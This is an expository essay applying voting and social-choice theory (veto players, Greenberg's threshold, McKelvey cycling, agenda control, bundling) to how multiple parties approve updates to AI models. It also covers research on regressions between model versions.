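Tsebelis cites the European Union's Single European Act of 1987 as evidence that vetoes slow change in practice. Before the Act, the member states' governments had an informal agreement to decide unanimously, so each had a veto. Afterwards a qualified majority could decide many matters, and within five years the governments had passed hundreds of measures and completed the single market. The sequence fits the theory, but the governments had adopted the new rule because they wanted a single market, so some of the legislation might have passed anyway. Ganghof (2003) considers veto explanations highly plausible from the start, since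 whoever holds a veto can be expected to use it. Because such explanations will sound right whether or not they are correct, there is reason to be strict about measuring what the veto players wanted.

### How demanding the rule should be

Decision rules that easily lead to deadlock also protect people from changes they would hate. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) consider a person who must choose a decision rule before knowing which decisions will come up. This person weighs two kinds of cost. External costs are the harm from decisions that others make against the person's wishes. They are highest if any single member can act for the whole group, fall as the rule requires more consents, and reach zero under unanimity. Decision costs are the time and effort needed to reach agreement, and they rise with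 each additional consent. The best rule requires the number of consents that minimises the sum of the two costs.

Decision costs rise steeply as a rule approaches unanimity, because the others need each member's consent. Suppose again that the scores in the main example are money. Once the reviewers have compensated O for accepting x, a gain of 8 is left to share. Under unanimity, each of the four can hold out for most of the 8. Under "O and at least two reviewers", the others can do without a greedy reviewer but not without O. Buchanan and Tullock expect the gains to go to the most stubborn and apparently unreasonable members, and they expect many good bargains to fail in large groups.

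They would therefore require near-unanimity only where a decision might severely harm someone, such as by taking away property, and would accept less in the ordinary business of government. They see nothing special in a simple majority, and remark that 51 per cent of the voters does not seem much preferable to 49. They also cite the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who thought that some public projects too unpopular to win a majority under standard taxes might quickly win near-unanimous approval if the costs were shared differently. A demanding rule gives people a reason to look for such arrangements. Such bargaining has a limit among reviewers of AI systems, because an outside evaluator that sells its consent is no longer judging the system on its merits.

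*Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (Rae, 1969) counts failing to make a wanted change as equal to making an unwanted one. A member loses a vote by supporting a proposal that fails or by opposing one that passes. Rae assumes that each member is as likely to vote yes as no, independently of the others, and that all issues matter equally. He looks for the rule under which a member loses least often. For four parties without vetoes, his method gives these chances.

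| Approvals needed | Wanted update fails | Unwanted update passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7/16 | 7/16 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 4/16 | 5/16 |
| 3 | 4/16 | 1/16 | 5/16 |
| 4 | 7/16 | 0 | 7/16 |

The rules in the middle do best. *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* (Taylor, 1969) gives a general proof of Rae's finding that simple majority minimises a member's losses. With an even number of parties, requiring exactly half the votes does equally well, as the table shows for two of four, but Rae warns that this threshold lets two separate coalitions win on the same issue. In the main example, O and C would replace q with y, A and B would vote to go back to q, and the two pairs could repeat this indefinitely.

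Rae's result depends on treating an unwanted change and the loss of a wanted one as equally bad, though he allows that a conservative would give unwanted change more weight. With four parties, requiring unanimity becomes better than requiring three votes once an unwanted update is more than three times as bad as missing a wanted one. An unwanted update seems likely to exceed that ratio if it might teach an assistant to help with poisons, but to fall far below it if it only changes how the assistant formats tables.

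Rae disagrees with Buchanan and Tullock less than it seems. He notes that they expected simple majority to have the lowest total cost in circumstances much like the ones he assumes, though he is less sure that their two costs can be added on a single scale. Rae (1975) later argued in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* that a universal right of consent is impossible. The approval rule for updates illustrates the difficulty. Under unanimity, each party can refuse to leave q, but none can refuse to keep it. A and C may both dislike the incumbent and still have to live with it for years without ever having agreed to it.

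*On the Optimal Majority Rule* fits a developer's situation better in one respect, because its proposals arrive at random over time, as training results often do. In its model, unanimity causes long delays while the group waits for a proposal that suits everybody, and a low threshold lets the group settle for a poor one. The best rule requires a share of votes equal to the chance that a given member gets more than the average benefit from a proposal. If a typical update gave 60% of the parties more than the average benefit, 60% of the votes should be enough.

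By Rae's count, giving the overseer (O) a veto helps the overseer and hurts the reviewers. Under "any three of the four", each party gets its way 11 times in 16. Under "O and at least two reviewers", O gets its way 12 times in 16 and each reviewer only 10. These figures assume that the votes are independent. In *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2017) drop that assumption and ask which rules guarantee, for every possible pattern of preferences, that at least one member gets its way more than half the time. Only weighted majority rules without ties do. Under these rules, each member has a fixed weight and the side with more total weight always wins.

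"O and at least two reviewers" is not such a rule, and the kinds of disagreement in the main example are enough to make it fail. Suppose five candidates are voted on in turn. All three reviewers support two of them, as they did x, and O opposes both. Each of the other three is supported by O and one reviewer, as y and z were, with a different reviewer each time. All five are rejected, so every party, including O, has been on the losing side in three of the five votes.

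The person in Buchanan and Tullock's analysis also chooses a rule without knowing who will gain from it. They admit that the analysis has little relevance where members can predict lasting coalitions and one coalition has a clear advantage. In the review of AI updates, the developer knows that next year it will still be the developer, will pay for the computing and will usually propose the updates. Its preference for a rule that includes its own veto is therefore weak evidence of which rule an impartial person would choose.

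## Behaviours that vary in many respects at once

The scale in the previous section measured only refusals, but an assistant that refuses the right number of doubtful requests may still explain its work badly or cost too much to run. To handle several respects at once, political scientists use the spatial model, which Miller (2014) explains from the basics in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*. The model represents each behaviour as a point, with one coordinate for each respect in which behaviours can differ. Each party has an ideal point and, in the simplest version, prefers whichever of two behaviours is closer to that point in straight-line distance.

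The earlier results change once behaviour varies in even two respects. The first coordinate is, as before, the number of doubtful requests out of ten that the assistant refuses. The second is how fully it explains what it has done, from 0 to 10. The developer, O, has its ideal at (2, 2), and the customer, C, at (4, 4). The outside evaluator, B, wants full explanations, and its ideal is (6, 9). The security team, A, fears that detailed explanations will help attackers, and its ideal is (9, 2).

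### Unanimity and the triangle of ideals

The ideals of O, A and B form a triangle, and C's ideal lies inside it. If all four parties must consent and every point is available, the locked-in behaviours are exactly the points inside the triangle or on its edges.

An incumbent outside the triangle always loses because everybody prefers the triangle's nearest point, as Crès and Ünver (2005) point out in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*. If the assistant is at (6, 0), refusing six requests and explaining nothing, the nearest point is (6, 2), and a move there gets all four votes.

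An incumbent x in the triangle never loses, for the same reason that Tsebelis's absorption rule holds. If O, A and B all preferred some candidate y, every point in the triangle would be nearer to y than to x. This is impossible, because x is in the triangle and cannot be nearer to y than to itself.

The same reasoning works for any group of parties. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them. A group can agree to leave x exactly when x lies outside the convex hull of its members' ideals. An incumbent is therefore locked in when it lies in the convex hull of every winning coalition's ideals.

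| Approval rule | Locked in when only refusals vary | Locked in when explanations vary too |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the three reviewers, with no vote for O | only 6 | nothing |
| Any three of the four | 4 to 6 | only (4, 4) |
| O and at least two reviewers | 2 to 6 | the straight line from (2, 2) to (4, 4) |
| All four | 2 to 9 | the whole triangle |

Lock-in shrinks under every rule because the parties can now trade. On the old scale, an assistant that refused five requests was stuck under "O and at least two reviewers", since O and C wanted fewer refusals but A and B wanted more. With the assistant at (5, 4), O and C can offer B slightly fuller explanations in return for fewer refusals. A move to (4.2, 4.3) passes because it brings all three closer to their ideals. Even under unanimity, the triangle of locked-in behaviours covers only about a quarter of the possible behaviours, compared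 with seven tenths of the old scale.

### Endless replacement under majority rule

If any two of the three reviewers can approve an update and O has no vote, no behaviour is locked in, because at least one pair of reviewers would always agree to change it. The table follows one series of updates and shows how far the assistant's behaviour is from each reviewer's ideal, so lower is better.

| Behaviour | A | B | C | Approved by |
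|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 5), the start | 4.2 | 4.0 | 2.2 | |
| (5, 3) | 4.1 | 6.1 | 1.4 | A and C |
| (10, 5) | 3.2 | 5.7 | 6.1 | A and B |
| (1, 8) | 10.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 | B and C |

A majority of the three reviewers preferred each new behaviour to the one before, but all three like the last behaviour less than the first. They would vote unanimously to return to the first, and the process could then repeat.

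In 1967 the economist Charles Plott worked out when a point can be unbeatable under majority rule. With an odd number of voters whose ideals all differ, the point must be one voter's ideal, and the other ideals must form pairs that lie in exactly opposite directions from it. With three reviewers, all three ideals must therefore lie on one straight line. *Collective choice with known preferences* calls the unbeatable point a "median in every direction", because any line through it has at least half the ideals on each side, counting those on the line.

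Small changes can break this symmetry. Saari (1997), in *The generic existence of a core for q-rules*, draws five ideal points that meet Plott's condition, shifts one slightly, and shows that the other four voters can then all agree to leave the centre. Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, found that even very modest differences in taste rule out the known conditions for a stable majority choice.

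McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that if voters judge behaviours by their distance from an ideal and no behaviour is unbeatable, a series of majority votes can lead from any behaviour to any other. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to almost any continuous preferences, provided that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. The votes can even end at a behaviour that everybody thinks worse than the starting one, as in the table.

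Miller explains the theorem with a circle called the yolk. A median line is one with no more than half of the ideals on either side, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. Unless Plott's symmetry holds, every point loses to some point further from the yolk's centre, so majorities can keep moving the system outwards. Once it is far enough out, a majority prefers the starting point, and returning there completes a cycle. But no single vote can move the system outwards by more than twice the yolk's radius. For the three reviewers the radius is about 1.6, so each update can take the assistant at most about 3.2 further from the centre.

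The yolk is usually small in a large electorate. In the simulations Miller describes, its radius with several hundred voters is about a quarter of its radius with a handful, though it can be much larger when voters cluster into two camps. Feld, Grofman and Miller conclude in *Limits on Agenda Control* that plausible series of votes will mostly end near the centre. This is more reassuring for a ballot of users than for a review panel of three or five, where the yolk can take up much of the space between the members' ideals.

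The instability also depends on how parties combine the different respects. *Collective choice with known preferences* shows that if each party adds up the distances in each respect, as a pedestrian does on a grid of streets, majority rule always has an unbeatable point when there are two respects. With three, such a point may not exist.

### How many approvals stop the cycling

A higher threshold restores an unbeatable behaviour, but the threshold has to rise with the number of respects. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, gives the exact requirement. With n parties and d respects, requiring k approvals guarantees an unbeatable behaviour, whatever the parties' ideals, exactly when

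*k/n > d/(d + 1).*

The share must exceed one half when behaviours vary in one respect, two thirds for two, three quarters for three and 99% for 99. The theorem assumes that the available behaviours form a bounded region with no gaps or dents. It also assumes that preferences are continuous and convex, meaning that a party who prefers two behaviours to a third also prefers every blend of those two to the third.

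When parties judge by distance, the convex hulls give a short proof that the threshold is high enough. Any d + 1 coalitions of k parties together leave out at most (d + 1)(n − k) parties, which is less than n if the share exceeds d/(d + 1). Some party therefore belongs to all of these coalitions, and its ideal lies in all of their hulls. Helly's theorem states that if every d + 1 of a finite collection of convex shapes in d dimensions share a point, then all the shapes do. All the coalitions' hulls therefore share a point, and no winning coalition would leave it.

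Greenberg shows that a lower threshold can fail by placing the ideals of d + 1 parties at the corners of a triangle, a tetrahedron or its equivalent in more dimensions. Wherever the incumbent is, all but one of the parties prefer some point on the face between their ideals. The rule "any three of the four" is safe when behaviour varies in two respects, but with three it fails if the four ideals are the corners of a tetrahedron.

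Greenberg also derives the threshold for a finite list of T behaviours, which is (T − 1)/T. For rules of this kind, this matches Nakamura's limit, so the threshold is the same for behaviours that vary in d respects as for a list of d + 1 separate behaviours.

Greenberg's threshold is high enough to guarantee an unbeatable point for any arrangement of ideals, but many arrangements have one at a lower threshold. For 435 voters in two dimensions, the formula gives 291 approvals. In two distributions that Miller plots, one of them split into two camps of nearly equal size, an unbeatable point exists when only 230 approvals are required.

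In a small panel that doesn't require unanimity, an unbeatable point can survive small shifts in the voters' preferences only if behaviour varies in few enough respects. Saari shows that when voters judge options by their distance from an ideal, and k of the n voters must agree, the number of respects can be at most 2k − n. If seven of eight voters must agree, the limit is six. With more respects than that, an unbeatable point exists only by coincidence.

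Saari illustrates the role of the threshold with papal elections. When a simple majority of cardinals was enough, the Church more than once ended up with a pope and an antipope, and in 1179 the Third Lateran Council raised the requirement to two thirds. A rival then had to persuade half of the pope's original supporters to switch, which takes many separate grievances. Reviewers of an AI model can disagree about many more than six things, so if developers could produce any behaviour they liked, a panel with a threshold short of unanimity and no vetoes would hardly ever lock in a behaviour. But if one party holds a veto, nothing can displace that party's ideal behaviour, however many respects there are.

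Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, found that if attitudes are similar enough, a 64% majority rule has no cycles, however many respects the behaviours vary in. They restrict both individual preferences and how preferences are distributed across the population. Judging behaviours by their distance from an ideal satisfies the first restriction. The second requires, roughly, that the ideals fill a convex region and are densest around a single peak, with no separate camps. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) weakened these conditions and showed that the average voter's ideal is unbeatable under the 64% rule.

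That could suit a vote among thousands of users, but the result does not apply to a panel of three, because its members form three separate camps. The average of the three reviewers' ideals is about (6.3, 5), and any two reviewers, a 67% majority, can agree on something they both prefer to that average.

### Small steps that please everyone

Under unanimity, the locked-in region also becomes thin when behaviour can vary in many respects. Four parties' ideals can enclose a solid in three dimensions, but in a hundred dimensions that solid has no volume, just as a flat triangle has none in three. An incumbent would lie exactly in it only by coincidence or because somebody put it there. This is the main reason not to expect lock-in in large systems, and it applies even if parties don't judge behaviours by their distance from an ideal.

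Let each party's score depend smoothly on the model's parameters. The gradient of a score is the direction in parameter space in which it rises fastest, and its length is the rate of the rise. A small step helps a party if it points less than 90 degrees away from that party's gradient. Then:

*A small step that all n parties prefer exists if zero does not lie in the convex hull of their n gradients.*

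Zero lies in the hull when some weighted average of the gradients, with no negative weights, is zero. The same weighted average of the parties' gains is then zero for every small step, to a first approximation, so no direction gives every score a positive initial rate of increase. If no such average is zero, the hull has a nearest point to zero, m, and every gradient extends at least as far in the direction of m as m does. A small enough step in that direction therefore raises every score. When parties judge by distance, their gradients point towards their ideals, and the condition becomes the one about the triangle.

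Gradients are linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. In that case no weighted average of them is zero, so there must be a step that every party prefers. Eight gradients in a space of a billion parameters will be linearly independent unless some constraint makes them dependent. By this argument, even eight parties with vetoes would rarely lock in a large model.

Finding the step is harder. If the parties' gradients are all at right angles to each other, a small step in a random direction helps each party with probability one half, independently of the others. It helps all n parties with probability 2 to the power −n, which is 1 in 16 for four parties and 1 in 256 for eight. Under "O and at least two reviewers", a random step would pass 1 time in 4. The odds fall quickly as the gradients come into conflict. Two parties both gain from 1 random step in 4 when their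 gradients are at right angles, but from only 1 in 36 when the angle is 170 degrees.

A random step also achieves very little. In a model with a billion parameters, it typically gives a party about 1/30,000 of the gain from a step of the same length along that party's own gradient. A developer who knows the gradients can do far better. If eight parties' gradients are equally long and at right angles to each other, a step along their sum gives each party about 35% of the most it could gain from a step of that length. So the difficulty is mostly that the developer does not know the gradients, because an outside evaluator's judgement rarely comes in a form that the developer can differentiate.

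### A model that training has already improved

Training moves a model towards points where gradients cancel out, so a trained incumbent is not the ordinary point in parameter space that the argument assumes. If a developer trains on a weighted sum of the parties' scores until no small step can raise it, the gradients of those scores, weighted the same way, sum to zero. The gradients are then linearly dependent, however many parameters the model has.

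Researchers who train one model on several objectives call such a point Pareto-stationary. A standard method for finding one, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, repeatedly computes the point nearest to zero in the convex hull of the gradients and moves the model in that direction, stopping when the nearest point is zero. The distance from zero to that nearest point is also the fastest rate, per unit of step length, at which the model can improve the score of the party that gains least. This rate approaches zero as training approaches a Pareto-stationary point. A change that improves every party's score may still exist, but the improvement may be too small for anyone to bother reviewing.

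More often, a developer trains mainly on its own objectives. If it reaches a point where no small change to the model would help it, its gradient is zero, and it has no first-order reason to approve any small update. If the developer has a veto, the model is then stuck, or nearly stuck, even if the reviewers all want to move it in the same direction. In practice, developers stop training for many reasons, including the cost of computing, so their gradients are unlikely to be exactly zero, but they may still be small compared with the reviewers'.

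Being Pareto-stationary is also weaker than being on the Pareto frontier, the set of behaviours that no available candidate improves on for some party without making another worse off. It only rules out small changes that improve every party's score to first order. A different architecture or a fresh training run could still produce a distant behaviour that every party prefers. No such behaviour exists if each score has a single peak and no plateaus, as with distance from an ideal, and every point is available, but it isn't safe to assume that a neural network meets these conditions.

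### Opposed aims, rough scores and limited updates

When two parties have exactly opposed aims, zero is also in the hull of their gradients, in any number of dimensions. A customer and a developer who cared only about the price of an answer would never agree to change it. But even a slight shared interest stops their gradients from pointing in exactly opposite directions. If both also care a little about speed, an update that makes the assistant faster without changing the price helps them both.

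Smoothness fails more often than it might seem. A reviewer who scores the assistant on a hundred pass-or-fail questions will see no change after most small steps. The reviewer's gradient is then zero, and because indifference does not count as consent, the reviewer withholds approval. The developer then needs a step large enough to turn a fail into a pass, and over that distance the gradients may no longer reliably predict what the other parties think.

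Some evaluators care most about the worst result, such as the assistant's lowest score on ten tests. If all ten scores are tied, a step has to raise every one of them to win that evaluator's vote. This makes the evaluator as hard to satisfy as ten ordinary reviewers. If the gradients of the ten scores are at right angles to each other, a random step has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of satisfying it.

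The argument also assumes that the developer can move all the parameters freely. Many updates change only a standing instruction or the setting of a filter, which leaves few directions to choose from. If the gradients point in random directions, Wendel's theorem gives the probability that some small step pleases every party.

| Independent directions the developer can change | Chance that a step pleasing all eight parties exists |
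|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 128 |
| 2 | 1 in 16 |
| 4 | 1 in 2 |
| 6 | 15 in 16 |
| 8 or more | certain |

Real reviewers' aims are not random, and shared interests would raise these chances. Still, the table shows that the case against lock-in depends heavily on having at least as many free directions as parties.

Political disagreement often involves very few dimensions. Crès and Ünver cite research on the United States Congress in which two dimensions almost always explain more than 80% of the variation in votes. They show that if the candidates' positions vary in only a few dimensions, chosen at random from a very large number of issues, then even Greenberg's worst case almost always has a position that a simple majority will not vote to leave.

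When a review requires unanimity, the same narrowing makes lock-in more likely. The assistant at (6, 0) refuses six requests and explains nothing, and all four parties would rather have it at (6, 2). If the developer can change only the number of refusals, the parties will disagree about every update, because O and C want fewer refusals, A wants more, and B is content with six. The assistant therefore stays at (6, 0). It would also stay there if the review procedure allowed a proposal to change refusals but not explanations.

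## Who proposes updates and how changes are bundled

A candidate update cannot pass unless somebody proposes it, which is why the assistant at (6, 0) stayed there. In the review of a learned system, the developer usually proposes updates because the reviewers cannot train the model themselves.

If only the overseer can propose updates and nobody can amend its proposals, it is as well protected as it would be with a veto. In the main example, the rule "any three of the four" lets A, B and C replace q with x. But if only O can propose updates, x never comes to a vote, because O likes it less than q. Once somebody finds w, the system moves to w and stays there, just as it does when O has a veto.

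### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out what a sole proposer can gain. Their model also applies to the scale of refusals. Suppose the developer, whose ideal is 2, makes the proposals and only the outside evaluator, whose ideal is 6, must consent.

If the assistant currently refuses 9, it is 3 away from the evaluator's ideal of 6, so the evaluator will accept anything from 3 to 9. The developer proposes 3, or strictly speaking slightly more than 3, because an indifferent party does not count as consenting here. Romer and Rosenthal count indifference as a yes. If the assistant currently refuses 5, the developer wants fewer refusals and the evaluator wants more, so no proposal suits both and the incumbent stays.

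| Incumbent | Evaluator accepts | Developer proposes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 to 10 | 2 |
| 9 | 3 to 9 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 to 8 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 to 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 to 7 | nothing |

The worse the incumbent is for the evaluator, the more the developer can get. When the incumbent is at 9, the developer gets almost all of the gain, because the evaluator ends up as far from its ideal as before, but on the other side. If the evaluator proposed instead, it would choose 6, and the developer would accept because 6 is closer to 2 than 9 is. Incumbents from 2 to 6 are locked in whichever party proposes. Who proposes therefore determines where in that range the system ends up, and it stays there afterwards.

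In Romer and Rosenthal's model of school budgets, an official who wants the largest possible budget makes one proposal. Voters accept or reject it by majority, and if they reject it, a fallback budget takes effect. Oregon law calculated the fallback by increasing a district's 1916 spending by 6% a year. They prove that if the fallback is below the median voter's ideal budget, lowering it further never lowers the budget that passes, and may raise it. Most voters may therefore be better off if the official can levy some tax without their approval. If every tax needs their approval, a no vote leaves the schools with nothing, and the official can use that threat to pass a very large budget.

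The law set the Oregon fallback, and the official could not change it. A developer built the incumbent, and may gain from leaving a fault in place if the fault bothers the reviewers more than it bothers the developer. However, the model assumes that there is only one vote and that the proposer knows exactly what the voters will accept. An evaluator who expects a second offer next month can refuse 3 and wait for something better.

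### Proposals that the developer withholds

The right to propose gives a party much less power when others can rewrite the proposal. Suppose only the developer can open a review, but any two of the three reviewers can then amend the update and adopt the result without the developer's consent. The assistant refuses 1 request in 10, and all four parties would rather it refused 2. But if the developer proposes 2, the evaluator and the security team will amend it to 6, the only number that no two reviewers would agree to change. The developer prefers 1 to 6, so it proposes nothing.

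Political scientists call this gatekeeping. In the example, it locks in every incumbent from 0 to 6, compared with 2 to 6 under "O and at least two reviewers". It can block a candidate that every party strictly prefers, because the candidate never reaches a vote.

Shepsle and Weingast (1987), in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, credit Denzau and Mackay (1983) with showing that a committee of the United States Congress may do worse by releasing a bill than by holding it back, since the full chamber can amend the bill into something the committee likes less than the existing law. Their remedy is to give the committee a second veto after the amendments. If the developer could likewise reject the amended update, the reviewers would know that it would refuse anything outside the range from 1 to 3. They would settle just below 3, and all four parties would be better off than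 at 1. *Gatekeeping*, a comparison of several two-stage procedures, also finds that gatekeeping is Pareto inferior to giving the same party an ordinary veto. This makes it unclear why any group would choose gatekeeping.

Shepsle and Weingast argue that congressional committees have such a second veto in practice, because their members dominate the conferences that reconcile the House and Senate versions of a bill. This would explain why taking a bill away from a committee achieves so little. The House can do so with 218 signatures, but the bills it freed this way almost never became law. Letting reviewers propose updates would achieve just as little if the developer kept its veto, because O would refuse x every time the security team proposed it.

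The reviewers could also promise not to amend. *Committee proposals and restrictive rules* (Banks, 1999) models a majority that decides whether to allow amendments after seeing a committee's bill. If policy varies in more than one respect, the majority almost always rules amendments out.

Full gatekeeping is probably rare in the review of AI models, because the developer has to train any amended version and can decline to do so. A regulator with the power to order changes would alter that, and a developer might then hesitate to reveal that it had learned to control some behaviour, for fear of being told how to set it.

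### Trades within one update

An update can contain several changes, and parties who would reject each change separately may accept them together. Suppose the developer and the evaluator must both consent. Change a shortens the assistant's safety checks, which saves the developer money. Change b gives the evaluator a full record of what the assistant does, which the developer must pay to store. Change c hides the assistant's intermediate steps. The table shows what each change is worth to each party, assuming a bundle is worth the sum of its changes.

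| Update | Developer | Evaluator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | +3 | −1 | fails |
| b | −1 | +3 | fails |
| a and b | +2 | +2 | passes |
| c | +1 | −4 | fails |
| a, b and c | +3 | −2 | fails |

If the parties voted on a and b separately, they would need to trade votes. The evaluator could support a today in return for the developer's support for b next month. But by then a would be in force and b would still leave the developer one point worse off, so the developer would do better to break its promise. Shepsle and Weingast make the same observation about legislators, who have no outside authority to enforce their bargains. If a and b are in one update, neither party has to trust the other to keep a promise.

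Adding c gets the package rejected. If c is separate work, the developer can drop it and resubmit the rest. Sometimes an opponent adds such a component on purpose. Shepsle and Weingast describe "killer amendments", which opponents attach to a bill in the hope that a veto holder will reject the whole bill.

A proposer can also get unpopular changes passed by bundling them with popular ones. The evaluator gains 2 points from a and b together, so the developer can add changes that reduce the evaluator's gain by less than 2 points in total, and the package still passes. This is the same take-it-or-leave-it offer as before, with changes in place of positions on a scale.

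If the rule does not require unanimity, a trade may also harm a reviewer who is not part of it. Suppose any two of the three reviewers can approve an update. One change is worth +3 to A, −1 to B and −3 to C, and another is worth −1 to A, +3 to B and −3 to C. Each fails by two votes to one. Together they are worth +2, +2 and −6, so they pass by two votes to one, although C loses more than A and B gain. Bundling therefore makes lock-in less likely under such a rule, but it lets through some changes whose scores add up to less than zero.

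### One issue at a time

McKelvey's theorem shows that a series of majority votes can lead almost anywhere, which leaves it unclear why legislatures ever settle on anything. In 1979 the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle proposed that their procedures are much of the reason. Legislatures divide their work among committees by subject and restrict the amendments that other members may offer. Together with the members' preferences, these arrangements can produce what he called a structure-induced equilibrium, an outcome that is stable because of the procedure.

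The three reviewers from the previous section have ideals, with refusals first and explanations second, of (9, 2) for the security team, (6, 9) for the evaluator and (4, 4) for the customer. No behaviour was stable when any two of them could change both numbers at once. If each update may change only one number, however, (6, 4) is locked in. It combines the median ideal for refusals, which is the evaluator's, with the median ideal for explanations, which is the customer's. Every proposal to move away from it gets only one vote. Only the security team wants more refusals, and only the customer wants fewer. Only the evaluator wants fuller explanations, and only the security team wants shorter ones.

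A vote on whole packages would overturn it. The evaluator and the customer would both prefer (5, 4.5), which is 4.6 from the evaluator's ideal instead of 5.0, and 1.1 from the customer's instead of 2.0. The procedure prevents that bargain, but it also keeps the reviewers from endlessly replacing one behaviour with another.

Voting on one issue at a time can do more harm when versions differ in three respects. Suppose the assistant has three optional safeguards, each adjustable from 0 to 10, and each reviewer wants a different one at 10 and the other two at 0. If all three are at 0, any proposal to raise a single safeguard fails by two votes to one. Yet every reviewer would prefer all three at 3, which is a straight-line distance of 8.2 from each reviewer's ideal instead of 10. Voting on one safeguard at a time therefore locks in the incumbent against a Pareto improvement.

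De Donder, Le Breton and Peluso (2010), in *Majority Voting in Multidimensional Policy Spaces*, compare two versions of issue-by-issue majority voting, one that takes the issues in a fixed order and one that does not. Both require that somebody can draft a proposal that changes one issue and leaves the rest alone. A legislature can draft such a proposal, but a developer usually can't retrain a model to change one behaviour without changing others.

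### What a new version breaks

Retraining a system to change one behaviour tends to disturb others, so a new version is a bundle of changes that nobody chose individually. Its average score may rise even though it fails on some cases that the old version handled correctly. Researchers call these failures negative flips. Yan and colleagues studied them in image recognition in 2021, and Xie and colleagues introduced the idea to language processing the same year.

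Recent measurements show that negative flips are common between versions of current models. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama the same instructions for grading a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with human ones. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite replaced version 3.1, exact agreement with the human grades rose from 46.8% to 54.1% on one set of queries and from 58.8% to 62.0% on another, but the newer model got 5.7% of the older one's correct grades wrong. Llama 3.1 got 6.7% of Llama 3's correct grades wrong, although overall agreement rose by more than half. Random variation is an unlikely explanation, at least for the Gemini Flash series, where three repeated runs gave almost identical averages.

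They gave each model two sets of instructions, one that asks for a grade outright and one that asks the model to rate how well the passage answers a list of questions. On the first set of queries, switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini reduced agreement from 55.8% to 35.6% with the direct instructions but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% with the list of questions. Two reviewers who used the model for the same job, but with different instructions, would have voted in opposite directions on the same update.

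Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small open models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. In five updates within the same model family, the old versions solved 43 to 125 problems on one programming test, and the new versions failed on 10 to 17 of those. On a second test, the old versions solved 121 to 296 problems, and the new versions failed on 17 to 40 of those. Each update therefore broke at least 8% of the working solutions on the first test and at least 5.7% on the second. These models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters and answered without an extended reasoning phase, so the rates may not carry over to the largest systems.

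Whether flips like these block an update depends on how many a reviewer will tolerate. Suppose a reviewer checks fifty cases that the old model gets right, and each has a 5.7% chance of breaking, independently of the others. A reviewer who rejects any update that breaks even one case will approve only about 5% of updates, while one who tolerates up to five broken cases will approve about 94%. Real cases are not independent, since similar questions tend to break together, but under a strict rule against any regression, a single broken case would still be enough to block an update.

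Developers can try to separate the changes bundled in an update. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes how Xie and colleagues train the new model under a limit, which may be zero, on its rate of negative flips, where it gets wrong a question the old model got right. The paper's own method is narrower and lets the update change an answer only by replacing it with a refusal, so the only possible regression is declining a question the model used to answer correctly.

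Such limits have drawbacks. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) studies image classifiers that must learn new categories. It protects the old categories by preserving the margin by which the correct category outscores the others, but notes that this can leave the new ones poorly learned. Training limits also don't help when a developer swaps in a component that somebody else trained. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines this situation for the part of a system that looks up documents.

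Another option is to keep the old model running and send it the questions on which the new one is likely to fail. Sheng and Lu tried this on a small scale. It requires predicting the failures, and they found no signal that worked best across all tasks and updates. The new model's confidence best predicted failures on multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, adding a measure of how much the two versions' probabilities differed helped more often.

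### Choosing among competing updates

A developer with several finished updates may ask its reviewers which one to adopt, instead of putting each to a vote against the current version. *Decentralised Update Selection with Semi-Strategic Experts* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2022) models this choice for blockchains, shared ledgers that no single company controls and whose users must agree on changes to the software. In the model, each update is either good or bad, and nobody knows which until it is running. Each expert has a voting weight and an estimate of the chance that each update is good, and may gain privately from a particular update.

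The experts approve or disapprove each update, and the update with the greatest total weight of approvals takes effect. When its quality becomes known, the experts receive payments in proportion to their weights. Suppose an expert earns 1 for approving a winner that turns out good or disapproving one that turns out bad, loses 3 for approving a bad winner, and gets nothing for disapproving a good one. If the expert thinks the winner is good with probability p, the expected payment is p − 3(1 − p) for approving it and 1 − p for disapproving it. These are equal when p is 80%, so an expert who cannot change the result should approve the winner only if at least 80% sure that it is good. The threshold depends on the payments.

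An expert who can change the result may have reason to lie. Amanatidis and colleagues give an example in which no set of votes is stable, with a threshold of 90% and no private gains. Experts 1, 2 and 3 have weights of 49, 41 and 10. Experts 1 and 2 find both updates good enough, but expert 1 is surer of the second and expert 2 of the first. Expert 3 approves only the first. If all are honest, the first update wins 100 to 90. Expert 1 then withdraws its approval of the first, and the second wins 90 to 51. Expert 2 withdraws its approval of the second, and the first wins again, 51 to 49. Expert 1 now has nothing to gain from lying, so it goes back to an honest vote. Expert 2 then does the same, and the cycle can start again.

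They therefore settle for an approximate equilibrium, in which no expert can multiply its expected payment by more than a fixed factor by voting differently. Honest voting is such an equilibrium, but the guarantee is weak. With the payments above and no private gains, the factor is 5, because an honest expert may expect as little as 0.2 when lying could earn it up to 1.

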